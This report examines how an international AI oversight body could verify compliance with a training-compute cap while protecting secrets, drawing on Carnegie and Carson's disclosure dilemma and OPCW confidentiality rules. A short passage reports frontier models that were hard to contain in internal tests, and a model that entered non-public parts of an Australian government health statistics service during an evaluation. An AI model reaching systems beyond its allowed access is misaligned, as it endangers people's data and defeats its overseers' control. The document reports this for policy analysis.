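# Designing international AI oversight bodies that must handle confidential information

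## What would an international AI overseer need to see, and why is it secret?

An international oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) would check whether its member states, and the companies they host, follow agreed rules on developing advanced AI. As of December 2026, no body has both that job and a right to inspect. Older organisations that do comparable work for chemical weapons and nuclear material have all found that states often have good reason to hide the information that would show whether they are complying. For AI, that information includes the models themselves, the methods companies use to train them, and how armies and intelligence services use them.

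Under a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, each member would have to show every year that no run on its territory exceeded the limit. The evidence it would need depends on how companies build AI systems.

### What would settle the claim

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers start with random weights and have the model predict piece after piece of a huge body of text and other data, while a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. This whole process is called a training run, and it may occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. "Compute" means both the computational work and the chips that do it. Developers also run evaluations, which test what a model can do (such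 as finding a flaw in a bank's software) and how it tends to behave. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of models relevant to such a treaty would keep changing.

The limit would probably be a number of operations (single additions or multiplications), say 10²⁶. Inspectors could estimate the total for a training run in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Fifty thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach the limit in about 58 days. The second is to use the engineers' rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. Two of the six go into making the prediction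 and four into working out how to adjust the weight. By this rule, a model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. If the two estimates for a run were very different, the inspectors would have reason to ask why.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The prover tries to show that it complies, and the verifier examines the evidence. States often have to be both at once. In an international body, the secretariat (the permanent staff, including any inspectors) verifies on behalf of all the members. Its staff come from many countries, some of them the prover's rivals, so it matters what the evidence contains beyond what they need to assess compliance.

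| Evidence | What it would help to settle | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A register of AI chips and their locations | The most compute the state could have used | Where the armed forces keep their machines |
| Power readings and chip usage logs | How hard and how long each data centre worked | The size and timing of every other job there |
| Training logs and copies of the weights saved along the way | Whether the declared run really produced this model | The developer's methods, and most of the finished model |
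| The training data, or samples of it | How many tokens the run consumed | Commercial sources and people's private details |
| The final weights | The size of the model | The model |
| Chip sales records, satellite images, staff testimony | Whether there are undeclared sites | Customers, intelligence methods, the names of informants |

Undeclared sites are the main difficulty for a verifier. One hidden training run would disprove a state's claim of compliance, but no single document could prove it. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. They also plan for the possibility that developers can spread a run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a verifier must look at small sites as well as large ones. And they allow for rapid improvement in algorithms, which would let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so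 a cap on operations would no longer limit capability as intended. A developer could also split one run in two and declare the halves separately. To catch this, a verifier would need to know what each job was for, which a power meter can't show.

Most proposals still begin with compute. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the reasons. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Outsiders can count the chips, which sit in large buildings that are hard to conceal, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. The scientists also acknowledge gaps, since a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction and smugglers can divert chips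 before anyone registers them.

A cap on training is also among the easier rules to check. To check a rule that developers must test their models before using them, a verifier would need to see the evaluation results, and to check a ban on some military application, it would need to see the application. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to verify those workings to another party. The weights alone would therefore not be enough to check such rules, and the verifier would need to run the model or watch somebody run it.

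### Four kinds of secret

Much of what the table lists is confidential, for largely unrelated reasons. Harack and colleagues expect verification to encounter personal, corporate and state secrets. Information that is dangerous in itself should be a fourth category, because it harms different people.

A company's training recipe is a trade secret. It includes the data the company used and in what proportions, the settings it chose, and what it tried and abandoned. A competitor who learned the recipe could skip the failed experiments, which account for much of the cost of developing it. This would hurt the company and its investors, and might also hurt a government that relies on its industry's lead.

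State and military secrets are different because no court can remedy the damage from a leak. An intelligence agency might, for example, use a model to sort intercepted messages in a data centre whose location is classified. An adversary who learned the location would know what to attack, and one who learned the data centre's capacity could estimate how much traffic the agency can read, and adjust accordingly. Either leak would harm the state and any agents or soldiers who depend on the system.

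Now suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives working instructions for making a virus spread more easily when someone phrases the request in a particular way. The transcript is the best available proof that the model fails a safety rule, but it also contains those instructions. With a trade secret, an inspector can ask the owner what may go into a report. Here the company's permission isn't enough, because it cannot accept the risk on behalf of the possible victims, who could live anywhere, including in countries that never joined the treaty.

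An overseer would see personal data in training material, records of what users typed, and information about staff. People tell AI models about their illnesses and marriages, so usage logs will contain some of these details. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check on developers, along with human audits, software records and hardware devices. If a company learned a whistleblower's name, that person could lose their job, and in some countries could face worse.

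Model weights can belong to all four categories at once. They embody the training recipe, a ministry of defence may rely on them, they can contain dangerous knowledge, and they sometimes reproduce private details from the training data word for word. They can also fit on a portable drive, since the 500 billion weights of the model above take up one terabyte at two bytes each.

A stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled. The owner still has the original, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft, whereas stolen nuclear material eventually shows up as a shortfall in the accounts. The copy works as well as the original, and the thief can make more within hours. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, bar a customer, repair a fault or switch the model off, but none of this affects a copy running elsewhere. The thief can also train the weights further,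 for instance to remove the model's refusals to help with weapons. Running the model takes chips, so a criminal gang would get less out of it than a government would. The commercial value of the theft fades as newer models appear, perhaps within a year, but the model's dangerous abilities don't fade as quickly. If an inspectorate let the weights leak, it could dismiss the culprit and compensate the company, but it couldn't stop the copy from being used.

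### Transparency against security

A state must be open to show that it is complying with an agreement, but that openness may make it less secure. If its leaders believe it will, whether or not they are right, that is enough to stop an agreement. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political problem for some of the agreements they examine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it most acute where basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal other facts of strategic value.

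Under a training cap, two disclosures that each seem harmless can together reveal confidential information. Suppose a government declares that a training run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has already published the model's number of weights, 500 billion. Anyone can divide the first figure by six times the second and learn that the company trained on 30 trillion tokens, a number it may have kept secret for commercial reasons.

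If a state refuses to show something, the verifier has to decide what the refusal means. Suppose every cheating state would turn inspectors away from a military data centre, but nine in ten honest states would too. A refusal would then raise the odds that a state is cheating by only a ninth. Refusal is useful evidence only when honest states have a tolerable way to allow inspection, and much of the design of existing inspection systems is meant to give them one.

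Without verification, states face a problem that Harack and colleagues compare to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. They note that new ways of checking on missiles in the last years of the Cold War widened the range of deals governments could consider, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces followed. For AI, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort, chiefly with equipment that confirms facts about a computation without revealing the computation itself. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

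That reading is fairly hopeful, and the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagree about the hardware part of it. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The brief does weaken the supposed tradeoff between transparency and security in one respect: developers already need many of the improvements behind hardware verification to protect their models from theft, so part of the spending on transparency would also improve security.

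### What exists in December 2026

None of the international arrangements now in place puts a state to this test, because none asks for its secrets.

The most prominent is between the United States and China. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in May to hold talks about AI, the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him on the aim of "moving from opaque to more transparency". When Xi visited the White House a few days later, the governments committed to hold a dialogue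 "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, reproduces both governments' official wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

That wording contains no duty to hand over documents, no inspection and no provision for confidential material. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The nearest thing to shared technical knowledge is a plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models (EconoTimes,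 *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026), which would reveal much less than exchanging the results. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

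The channel could still raise the problem of secrecy sooner than its founders expect. A government that warns another about a runaway model reveals that the model exists and some of what it can do, and the models most likely to need a warning may be ones the public has never seen. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that the two American companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. One incident has already crossed a border. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service; the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An overseer that examined only products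 on sale would miss both the strongest systems and the period of internal training and testing, when incidents like this can happen. Some national evaluators test models before release, on terms they agree with the companies, but each answers to a single government.

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is meant to synthesise existing non-military research in a yearly report that prescribes no policy, a task that requires no access to confidential information. The Dialogue, a forum for governments and others, first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI, and he sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty that would.

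China has gone further in building an institution. It first proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The list accompanying SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) shows 37 members by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but not the United States. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and sets out its functions: matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, scientific cooperation, and work with the UN and other organisations. These functions do not include a right to inspect,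 a duty to declare training runs, or a power to obtain confidential information.

The Council, in which every member sits, may create subsidiary bodies, so WAICO could in principle come to demand more of its members. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog essay by Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University, argues that WAICO should monitor compliance with binding safety standards, but the signatories have not agreed to any such standards or monitoring. For now, joining puts none of a member's secrets at risk and gives it no way to check on anyone else.

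Huang takes the nuclear agency as a model while denying that AI resembles nuclear technology. What carries over, in Huang's view, is the experience of an institution that had to promote a technology and restrain it at the same time. Experience with other people's secrets is likewise to be had only outside AI, mainly from these bodies and one failed attempt:

- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
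- The International Atomic Energy Agency, in Vienna, runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks meant to detect any diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons.
- The World Trade Organization, in Geneva, appoints panels that rule on trade disputes between governments, often on evidence full of companies' business secrets.
- The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, sometimes with the help of material that governments supply in confidence.
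- The UN Special Commission and its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, searched Iraq for banned weapons between 1991 and 2003, partly on tips from foreign intelligence services.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectorate at all; talks on a protocol to give it one collapsed in 2001.

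## Why would a state give its secrets to an international body?

An international organisation has no spies and usually cannot order a company to hand over its records. Its inspectors, if it has any, can find some evidence, but it often depends on governments to reveal the best-hidden violations, and they can withhold what they know. In the mid-1990s the United States helped found and fund a United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but refused to share intelligence that linked top leaders to the atrocities. The lead prosecutor soon complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments.

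In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson try to explain why governments refuse to give sensitive information to international organisations, and what would change this. Most earlier scholars valued these organisations for sharing information among their members. Carnegie and Carson think such sharing does harm when the information is sensitive, because a government that expects its evidence to reach everyone will often not submit it.

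### The disclosure dilemma

They define sensitive information as private information that, if widely released, would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever disclosed it. They study two kinds, national intelligence and companies' internal data.

A state that discloses secret information may gain by exposing a violator, or by clearing itself or a friend. Carnegie and Carson call this gain the incrimination benefit, although it covers exoneration too. The loss, which they call the adaptation cost, comes when others act on what they have learned. Both were large in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The US government published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won it support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. Publishing them also revealed a good deal about how American intelligence worked. Carnegie and Carson quote an internal memorandum of March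 1963, which warned that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Once a secret is revealed, the people it exposes may adapt by destroying the evidence. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, Bosnian Serbs went back and destroyed the graves. Carnegie, in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, points out that revealing a cyber weapon can also quickly make it unusable. When company data is revealed, competitors and investors adapt. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give details of its shipbuilders' input costs, saying that this would put them at a disadvantage. Outsiders could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a real trade secret or hiding proof of its own wrongdoing.

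A state faces a dilemma over disclosure only when sharing a secret would both help and hurt it substantially. It will stay silent if it has nothing to gain, and it can publish the secret if exposure wouldn't hurt it. Some secrets also stop being sensitive because the data are old, a leak is coming anyway, or the state the intelligence is about is too poor to move its programme underground. An AI developer might therefore share the training logs of a model two generations old but refuse to share this year's.

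Under a cap on AI training, the most common disclosure would be a state's evidence about itself. A safe channel would encourage only compliant states to disclose, since a state that had broken the cap would gain nothing from proving it. This would help the verifier by making refusals more informative, because a refusal is weak evidence of cheating when most compliant states also refuse. If a trusted channel cut refusals among compliant states from nine in ten to one in ten, and every cheating state still refused, a refusal would raise the verifier's estimate of the odds that a state was cheating tenfold.

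### Why a bare conclusion persuades so few

A state could try to escape the dilemma by publishing its conclusion and removing whatever would give away a source or a trade secret. Carnegie and Carson argue that this practice, known in intelligence work as "scrubbing", usually fails, partly because other people need the details it removes. A prosecutor can't build an indictment on a summary. A trade panel's ruling may depend on one firm's balance sheet or supplier contracts, which an industry-wide total doesn't show. Peacekeepers told only that someone has broken a ceasefire don't know where to look.

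Scrubbing also makes the accuser less credible. The accuser almost always has a stake in the outcome, and the missing details might have overcome a sceptic's doubts. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Carnegie and Carson quote, observes that a recipient who knows nothing of the source may reasonably "suspect that they are being manipulated". If Washington announced that a rival had exceeded the training cap at an undeclared site but declined to say how it knew, governments not already inclined to believe the charge would have little reason to change their minds.

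Showing the raw evidence only to close allies is safer, but the votes a state still needs usually belong to other countries. In Carnegie and Carson's example, American officials might trust Britain and Australia with raw nuclear intelligence but need the support of Ghana and Estonia on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors.

### What the organisation does with a secret

With a confidentiality system, the state has another option. It can give the details to the organisation alone, and the organisation then makes its conclusions public. Carnegie and Carson divide this work into three stages.

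The secretariat first receives and protects the material. Sometimes this is simple, as when an intelligence service briefs a handful of senior officials, who lock any papers left behind in a safe. But a trade dispute can involve a large volume of company documents that panellists, lawyers and technical staff all have to read. The organisation then needs secure computers, sensitivity grades, a list of who may see what, and penalties for disclosure.

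Next, its experts assess whether the material is accurate and what it proves, comparing it with other submissions and anything else they can find. This may require additional specialists. The nuclear agency added specialists in satellite imagery, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) assigned experts in economics and the behaviour of firms. An organisation with inspectors can also treat the material as a tip and send them to investigate. The organisation may be free to publish what its inspectors find, since that is its own evidence, so the informant's material can stay confidential.

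At the last stage the organisation publishes its conclusion, perhaps with a redacted version of the full report.

An international body must be able to keep secrets, or states will share few with it. It also needs a reputation for impartial, technical judgement, because members have to accept its findings without seeing the evidence. Carnegie and Carson suggest that careful attention to staff nationalities and a record of rejecting faulty tips help to earn that reputation.

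These two requirements are a useful check on proposals for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States, unfiltered. A third country deciding whether to submit a secret would have to assume that the United States would see it. The body's security measures would therefore not protect a secret that the country wanted to keep from the United States in particular.

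### How safe does the channel have to be?

Suppose that a state gains 10 units of benefit from exposing a violator but suffers 30 units of harm if its evidence becomes public. Publishing the evidence would leave it 20 worse off, so without a confidential channel it stays silent. Now suppose that a trusted body offers to issue a finding without releasing the evidence. Some governments will discount a finding they can't check, so assume the state gets 80 per cent of the benefit, or 8. If the evidence leaks, the state suffers the full 30 units of harm. With a probability *p* of a leak, its expected gain is 8 − 30*p*. The state therefore gains from sharing its evidence with the body only if *p* is below 8/30, or about 27 per cent.

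So the body doesn't have to be leakproof. Carnegie and Carson make the same point without the numbers. One official told them that his organisation's members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still use those systems, which keep everyone else out.

The calculation is too favourable to the body, however. The probability must cover the whole period in which the secret stays sensitive, and a 5 per cent risk each year reaches 27 per cent in about six years. The finding can also give away a source when nothing has leaked. If inspectors drive straight to one unmarked building, its owner will guess that somebody talked. Suppose this guess alone reduces the state's gain by 3. Its expected gain becomes 5 − 27*p*, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 19 per cent.

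The harm from a leak also varies greatly with what is in the file. If the file held the weights of a frontier model, and losing them would do 3,000 units of harm instead of 30, the chance of a leak would have to stay below 0.3 per cent. Few organisations could promise that, which is a reason to look for ways of checking a model without taking a copy. The harm also depends on who reads the file. A neutral country's spies might do little harm with it, while the accused state could use it to find the informant.

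Using a single probability also implies that someone knows it, but governments have to guess it from the body's reputation. One well-publicised leak could make all of them revise their guesses at once. Carnegie and Carson deliberately set aside some other motives. A government may prefer to use its information as leverage in private talks, or to win an argument at home. It may even want the rule to fail, in which case no improvement in security will persuade it to share its evidence.

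### Does better protection bring in more secrets?

Carnegie and Carson gathered data on the practices of 106 international organisations and report that almost half have some process for handling sensitive information, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*. That shows demand for confidentiality systems. To find out whether these systems work, Carnegie and Carson compare what states did before and after an organisation changed its rules.

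After inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to accept intelligence from some members about others, and it strengthened its ability to protect that intelligence. In their article *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They conclude that the stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

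The direction is what their theory predicts, but the timing makes the cause hard to isolate. The Cold War ended just as the reforms began, which could have changed both what Washington was willing to share and which countries wanted a bomb. Carnegie and Carson consider this alternative explanation in their book, but they also argue that the end of the Cold War made the reforms politically possible, so the effects of the two are still hard to separate. The number of suspected facilities is also an awkward measure, because it falls whether governments give up secret sites or hide them better. And any count of intelligence sharing will miss some, because the sharing is itself secret.

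*Secrets in Global Governance* uses archives and interviews to study American disclosures to the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The Yugoslav tribunal adopted rules to protect what governments gave its prosecutor, and the United States then supplied intelligence that helped to indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. Carnegie and Carson find that when the United States had a political interest in a prosecution, such protections led it to share considerable intelligence, which increased arrests and indictments. The condition about political interest matters because NATO was bombing Yugoslavia when the tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, so American interest in prosecuting him had grown along with American confidence in the safeguards.

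The trade evidence is less vulnerable to this sort of problem. *Secrets in Global Governance* uses new data on information sharing with the WTO and finds that reforms to protect sensitive information increased its supply and boosted trade in the relevant industries. A general political thaw should help all industries, so it is a less likely explanation for gains concentrated where company secrets matter most. The measurement is indirect, though. In a 2018 draft of their theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson list redactions as an outcome to examine for both trade and investment. Redactions suggest that a panel received something confidential, but they would also increase if officials simply became more cautious.

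Investment disputes offer a way to test the theory in a case where confidentiality became weaker. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank group, handles claims by foreign companies against governments. Leaks and a crisis of legitimacy led it to weaken its confidentiality system and become more open. If the theory is right, companies and governments should then have become warier and the centre less useful, and the book does argue that greater openness can harm an organisation's ability to uphold its rules. This case matters to the overall argument because steady growth in cooperation over the decades could explain improvements after protection got stronger, but not a decline after it got weaker. However, the crisis alone could have put off investors.

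Carnegie and Carson also asked practitioners about leaks, and report that sensitive information rarely escapes from the organisations they studied. They credit staff cultures that reward discretion, states' habit of showing material only to a few vetted people, and the small size of bodies with narrow tasks. One official said the secretariat had built a separate, secure computer system for sensitive technical details. The interviews are good evidence that insiders trust these arrangements but weaker evidence that the arrangements work, since insiders have a professional interest in saying they do and may never learn of a successful theft.

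Together, the four tests make it likely that protection increases disclosure when a state already wants to disclose. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, reaches a compatible view from practice in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014). He holds that intelligence sharing creates risks for both the agencies and the verifiers, but is critical to checking arms control agreements. The tests give little guidance on which protections to adopt. The reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* wanted to know how far confidentiality systems differ, what they cost, and whether some suit certain organisations better than others.

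### Who steers a body that depends on tips?

A safe channel doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Carnegie and Carson expect states to report their rivals and protect their friends, and outsiders usually can't know what a government has held back. The United States shares more intelligence with the nuclear agency than any other country does. As a result, Ethics & International Affairs notes, the agency has given more scrutiny to countries such as Iran and less to American allies such as Pakistan. (Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency had fewer rights there in any case.)

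Carnegie and Carson answer that a reputation for analysing evidence fairly is distinct from a reputation for receiving a balanced supply of it. That answer seems too optimistic. If ten states break a training cap, five of them friends of the best-informed power and five its rivals, that power might report only the rivals. Even if the body checks all five reports fairly and makes no errors, it will have condemned only one side, and its members might reasonably lose faith in it.

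The body would depend less on states for secrets if it could gather sensitive information itself, but states rarely allow this. They regard intelligence collection as a core part of sovereignty, they don't want to pay for a second set of spies, and they suspect that the body might one day use its powers against them. The surveillance drones that UN peacekeepers fly are a controversial exception.

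Secrecy also weakens accountability. Officials reach conclusions from files that most members never see, so outsiders will struggle to spot a mistake or a bribe. Carnegie and Carson accept that this increases the risk of corruption and makes even sound judgements look unaccountable. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, studied product-level trade flows for all WTO disputes between 1995 and 2011. They argue that private negotiations let the two sides strike deals that disadvantage countries outside the dispute. Their study concerns secret bargaining, which a body could restrict while still protecting secret evidence, for instance by publishing the terms of every settlement.

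### When publicity makes things worse

The case for confidentiality systems assumes that exposing violations strengthens the rules. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, had already argued that this is sometimes false. Governments that learn how many others cheat may conclude that cheating carries little shame. A government that learns of a neighbour's secret weapons programme may start its own.

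They model the problem as a game between three states. State A may break the rule. An enforcer, E, sees whether it has, but state B doesn't. E wants as few violations as possible and can either publicise what it knows or hide it, though hiding it has a small downside for E. E publicises if exposure would make A back down, or if A would carry on but B would keep to the rule anyway. It hides the violation only when A won't back down and B would break the rule on hearing of it, because publicity would then lead to two violators instead of one.

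Declassified American documents on secret nuclear programmes fit this pattern fairly well. In an early version of the study, Carnegie and Carson counted 13 cases, and placed Israel, India and Pakistan among those that Washington hid because it did not expect the programmes to be reversed and feared that other states would imitate them. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's weapons that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

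Pakistan is also an example in the draft of the later book, where American silence about its programme in 1978 illustrates the fear of revealing sensitive information. The United States may have had both motives. A confidentiality system would have eased its worry about sources, but not about what Pakistan's neighbours would do once the agency announced its finding.

An AI overseer could face the same problem. Carnegie and Carson consider reactive violations most plausible where breaking a rule brings a military or economic advantage, and a very large training run might bring both. If the body confirmed that a state had exceeded the cap and meant to continue, rivals might begin runs of their own, and a government that foresaw this might never submit its evidence. Concealment also does harm, because members who know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations will suspect more of them than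 they hear about. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, may reduce this suspicion. It can do so only for violations that a government reports to it or that its own inspectors find.

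## How do chemical weapons inspectors protect what they learn?

Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make ink, medicines and pesticides, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to inspect private factories as well as army depots to check that nobody is making weapons. It has done so since the Chemical Weapons Convention, which now has 193 members, came into force in 1997. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written late in the negotiations, reports a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement.

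The members set out their protections in two documents. One is a short annex to the treaty, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. It is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The other is a much longer Policy on Confidentiality, which the members adopted in 1997 and the OPCW (2017) has since revised.

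### One figure, from the factory to the archive

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes that is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. If a competitor learned that a company made 412 tonnes of it last year, they could work out the company's market share and guess its spare capacity.

A company reports its figures to its own government first. The treaty binds states, so each state needs a law that makes firms report. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares these laws. Japanese manufacturers must keep a diary in a format set by a ministry, and a Canadian firm that fails to report risks a fine of up to 500,000 dollars. Tanzman and Kellman warn that compliance would probably be insufficient without such penalties. They also want national laws to punish anyone who wrongly discloses what firms report, because companies will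 report more willingly if they trust their own government.

The government then includes the figure in its annual declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. The annex allows the OPCW to require only the minimum information it needs. For thiodiglycol that includes the exact tonnage, but for a group of chemicals with much larger civilian uses, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A treaty on AI training could likewise let developers declare a range of compute instead of an exact total, so that outsiders could no longer calculate the amount of training data by dividing the total. One of the ranges would have to end at the cap, so that declarations still showed whether developers were under it.

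Only the state that supplied the figure and the OPCW's Director-General can make it confidential, and the Director-General can do so only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the treaty. The Director-General has to weigh the possible damage, and any advantage a leak would give someone, against the needs of verification and the benefits of informing the public. The company has no right to make the figure confidential. Greco noticed this in the draft and thought it would be enough for governments to take account of companies' suggestions.

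Confidential material then gets one of three labels. In 2024 the secretariat added a fourth label for everything that is not confidential, as its deputy head explained in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024).

| Label | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Official (new in 2024) | None that would justify secrecy | All unclassified material |
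| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a firm | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and what each bought |

A state that submits a declaration can give it any of the three confidential labels. If the state forgets, the Director-General applies a provisional label and asks the state which one it wants. The label lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and nobody can lower it without the state's written consent. Even unclassified material stays inside the organisation and its member governments until someone with authority clears it for release.

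The label determines how carefully people must handle the figure, but not who may see it. Access depends on need-to-know, the rule that a person sees confidential material only if their task requires it. OPCW staff have to show such a need, but every member government is assumed to have one because it must be able to satisfy itself that the others are complying. The annex therefore entitles all 193 governments to the annual declarations, whatever their label. They must protect what they receive about as well as their own comparable secrets, and explain how they do so if the Director-General asks.

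So a rival government, perhaps one that owns a chemical company, can read that the plant made 412 tonnes. Carnegie and Carson describe a much more restrictive arrangement, in which only the secretariat holds the details and members see a conclusion. Sharing the figures with members is tolerable because the most damaging information doesn't go into declarations. Photographs, site plans and other papers that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up there. Inspectors read them at the plant and treat them as Highly Protected, but the papers never reach The Hague, so nobody can steal a copy from the OPCW's files. A developer's training logs could similarly stay at its data centre while every member received the declared total.

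Inside the secretariat, staff file the figure under a code instead of the plant's name, as far as effective verification allows. Someone who stole one file would then not know which plant the figure came from, although the code would hide very little in a country with only one thiodiglycol plant.

The OPCW's rules are designed to make it rare for information to be released outside the organisation and its member governments. The Director-General may publish general information about how the treaty is working, and facts about a particular state if they are unclassified and that state agrees. To send confidential material to another body, such as the UN Security Council, the OPCW needs either the state's consent or a decision by its members. Even if the members approve, the Director-General must seek the state's written consent, but the state may not use a refusal to escape its obligations.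 The secretariat should also remove anything the recipient doesn't need.

### The people who see it

The written description of each post in the secretariat sets out which confidential information its holder may see. Rank alone doesn't entitle anyone to see it. Staff need written permission in each case to see Highly Protected material. To copy it, they normally need the consent of a senior colleague, who may require a witness. Staff number the copies and record who has looked at each item and when.

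The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on its territory. For inspectors, notice of their proposed appointment serves the same purpose, and the Convention lets a state refuse a particular inspector. The annex gives states no comparable veto over office staff, but a government that suspects an official of working for a foreign intelligence service has a month to object.

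Each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The annex separately forbids staff to disclose secrets after they leave, with no time limit. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), inspectors normally serve for at most seven years, so every year some of them return to the job market knowing other countries' secrets. Someone who joined at 35 could be free of the agreement at 47. By then the production figures they had seen would be worthless to a competitor, but a manufacturing process might not be. If a former inspector sold it, the company could not claim its losses from the OPCW, because under the annex the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Director-General can only investigate, punish those responsible and, in serious cases, lift their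 immunity from prosecution.

The annex also forbids inspectors to record information that they pick up incidentally and that has nothing to do with compliance. The Policy on Confidentiality counts even dust on a boot as information, because a laboratory could analyse it and learn what catalyst the plant uses. A host can ask inspectors to change their clothes, leave personal belongings at the door or clean their instruments, and as a last resort can keep the equipment. Inspectors must return irrelevant material or destroy it while the host watches. Experts may still remember an unusual reactor, so the system relies on the choice of staff, their training and their fear of punishment to stop them from disclosing what they remember.

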